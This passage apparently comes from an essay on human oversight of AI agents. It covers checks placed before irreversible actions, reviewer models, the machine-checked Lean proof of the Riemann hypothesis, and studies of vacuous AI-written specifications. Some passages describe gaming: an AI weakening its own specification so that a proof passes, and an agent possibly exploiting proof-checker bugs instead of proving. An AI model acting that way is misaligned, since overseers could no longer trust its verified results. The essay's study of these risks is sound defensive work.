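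The guarantee holds exactly for the automata CEDAR has learned, but these may differ from what the user meant. CEDAR can only use conditions the game already reports, such as "it is night". If CEDAR leaves out a condition that matters, the controller may reliably enforce the wrong rule.

People can correct a misunderstood rule by supplying counterexamples. In the demonstrations, the sleeping rule took eight human corrections, a rule to mine only at night took five, and a rule to stay in a particular forest took four. One author, who knew what the rules should mean and how automata work, supplied all the reported feedback, so the demonstrations don't show that an ordinary overseer could find the same errors. Chen and colleagues write that the comparison with Voyager and CodeAct used no human corrections. However, the sleeping rule has nine states in both the human-feedback demonstration and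 the combined controller, and the paper does not make clear how the two versions differ.

The forest rule has only two states, so most people could probably check it at a glance. The "sleep at night" rule has nine, which is a lot for such a simple idea, and the experiments with signal temporal logic give little reason to assume that people would notice a loophole in it.

### Checking actions before they happen

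The assertions in the Minecraft experiment are a simple form of run-time checking. They helped both agents obey the rule more often, but they ran only after a piece of the agent's code had finished, so a long-running program could keep working well into the night. Rewording the rule would not have fixed this, because the check was in the wrong place.

Checks on an irreversible action have to happen before the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly argues that an agent that asks for human approval only after committing an irreversible action is notifying the person rather than giving them control.

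Computer systems already check requests in advance when they decide who may open a file or change a record. Amazon Web Services has a language for such rules, called Cedar, which is unrelated to the Minecraft agent. According to Lean, the website of a programming language for machine-checked proofs, Amazon's engineers proved security properties of a model of Cedar and tested the model against the production code. That work concerns authorisation in general, but an agent's requests could pass through the same kind of check. Take the rule

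$$\Box\,\bigl(\mathit{delete}(f)\rightarrow f\in\mathit{project}\bigr)$$

A rule might allow an agent to delete a file only if the file belongs to the current project. Software can enforce this rule without any model of the agent, as long as it checks every deletion first. An overseer can also understand the rule easily.

Rules about single actions don't prevent all harm. An agent barred from deleting files outside the project could still erase their contents, or do damage through a series of steps that are each allowed. These rules work best for clear boundaries, such as which accounts an agent may touch, and are much less useful for an aim like "don't break anything the customer relies on".

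A second language model can check work against vaguer aims, but it can't guarantee that the work meets them. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that coding agents ran a recognised check after only 6–14% of the turns in which they edited something. When a separate model reviewed the work before acceptance and sent its findings back for repair, average accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points on two coding benchmarks, at no more than 1.25 times the original cost. The accuracy figures measure completed tasks and don't show whether the review prevented harm.

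### What people still read in a machine-checked proof

People could also require an agent to deliver a machine-checked proof with its code, so that they would have to review only the specification. One of the developers in the interviews hoped to use tests in a similar way, treating the code as a black box if people could guarantee that the tests captured what they wanted.

One extreme example is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. That is too much for anyone to read, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day.

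Machine checking spared them from following the argument, but they still had to examine the statement. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, already contained one. In ordinary notation it is

$$\forall s\in\mathbb{C}:\ \bigl(\zeta(s)=0\ \land\ s\neq1\ \land\ s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\}\bigr)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

It means that every zero of the zeta function has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at the negative even numbers. The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the formal statement excludes that point with the condition $s\neq1$.

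A reader also has to trust the definition of ζ. If it were wrong, the same line could state an easy fact about some other function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes building the theory of zeta and related functions and using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Proofs of known theorems are good evidence that the underlying definitions are right.

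According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had carefully vetted the statement, and two independent tools confirmed that the 17 million lines of code prove exactly that. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the main theorems depend only on three standard axioms, so the proof did not assume its conclusion.

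Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof, although Breitner had not seen one do so without instructions. The community therefore ran several independently written checkers on the Riemann proof. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

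According to ENTER.CO, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that no human understands the proof yet. Mathematicians care about this because they want to know why a theorem is true. An overseer may be willing to do without that understanding if the specification is right.

### Why a software specification is harder to judge

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859, and generations of mathematicians have agreed on what it means. Its formal statement was in the library before Claude found the proof, so Claude could not make the task easier by changing it. For most programs, somebody has to write a new specification, which perhaps only a handful of people will ever read and which changes whenever the requirements do. If a single AI model writes the code, the specification and the proof, it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification.

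Even famous mathematical problems can be hard to state formally. Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* collection marks its statement of the Hodge conjecture as incomplete and not a valid target for a proof.

For a software example, take a program that should return the largest number in a list. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show a specification that only requires the result to be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, whatever the list. A stricter rule might require the result *r* to be at least as large as every number in the list, but for the list 5, 3, 7 this still allows 100. The result must also be in the list *L*:

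$$(\forall x\in L:\ r\ge x)\ \land\ r\in L$$

An empty list has no largest number, so no program can satisfy this rule for every list. Someone has to decide what the program should do when the list is empty. Specifying a payment system leaves far more room for mistakes than this one-line task.

### How often AI-written specifications are wrong

Vempaty and colleagues found that a high verification rate can mean little. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a 2025 method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. They then looked for postconditions, which state what must be true when a program finishes.

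| Benchmark | Passed the verifier | Of those, had any postcondition | Of those that passed, had one tied to a separately defined specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

For about nine in ten of these "verified" programs, the verifier had proved properties such as termination, but not that the program gives the right answer. The example in the original method's prompt had no postcondition, so this result doesn't show that Claude cannot write them. A postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification, so the last column undercounts the useful postconditions.

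Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every proof to refer to a defined specification, but 11% of the verified programs on one benchmark and 15% on another still failed hidden tests. Incomplete specifications are a likely cause, although the tests alone can't confirm this.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a harder and more realistic task. They gave three models a written requirement and a possibly faulty C program, and had them write a specification. If the program is faulty, a faithful specification should make verification fail. For 903 faulty programs, each model's specification was classified as correct only about a quarter of the time.

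Many of the other specifications were unusable or too complicated to classify, which gives a developer a reason to look again. The dangerous specifications were those that let a faulty program pass, which happened for 4% to 9% of the faulty programs, depending on the model. This was more often because the specification had copied the program's mistake than because it was too weak. When the specification copies the mistake, a reviewer who compares it with the code will find no discrepancy.

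These figures probably don't show the best the models can do, since the researchers switched off their extended reasoning. The automatic classification also agreed only moderately with human judgement. But the study shows a problem with using verification rates to compare tools, which is that a specification that copies the code is easier to prove. On correct programs, the models' specifications passed 23% of the time when they saw only the code and 18% when they also saw the requirement.

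Hiding the code while the model writes the specification would prevent copying, but the model would then lack details that the verifier needs. When models were given only the requirement and the program's inputs and output type, just 9% of their specifications passed on correct programs. As a compromise, Wang and colleagues had the model infer the expected behaviour from the requirement before showing it the code. This made almost no difference until they added repeated rounds of feedback and repair, which raised the share of correct specifications for faulty programs from 25% to 29%.

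Tests can catch some of the errors that a verifier misses. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together produced annotations that allowed 98% of 110 Dafny programs to pass verification. Test cases consistently exposed weak postconditions, including some for code that had already passed. Test cases also give people something concrete to judge, as PICK's example runs do. People can easily see, for example, that 100 is not the largest number in 5, 3, 7.
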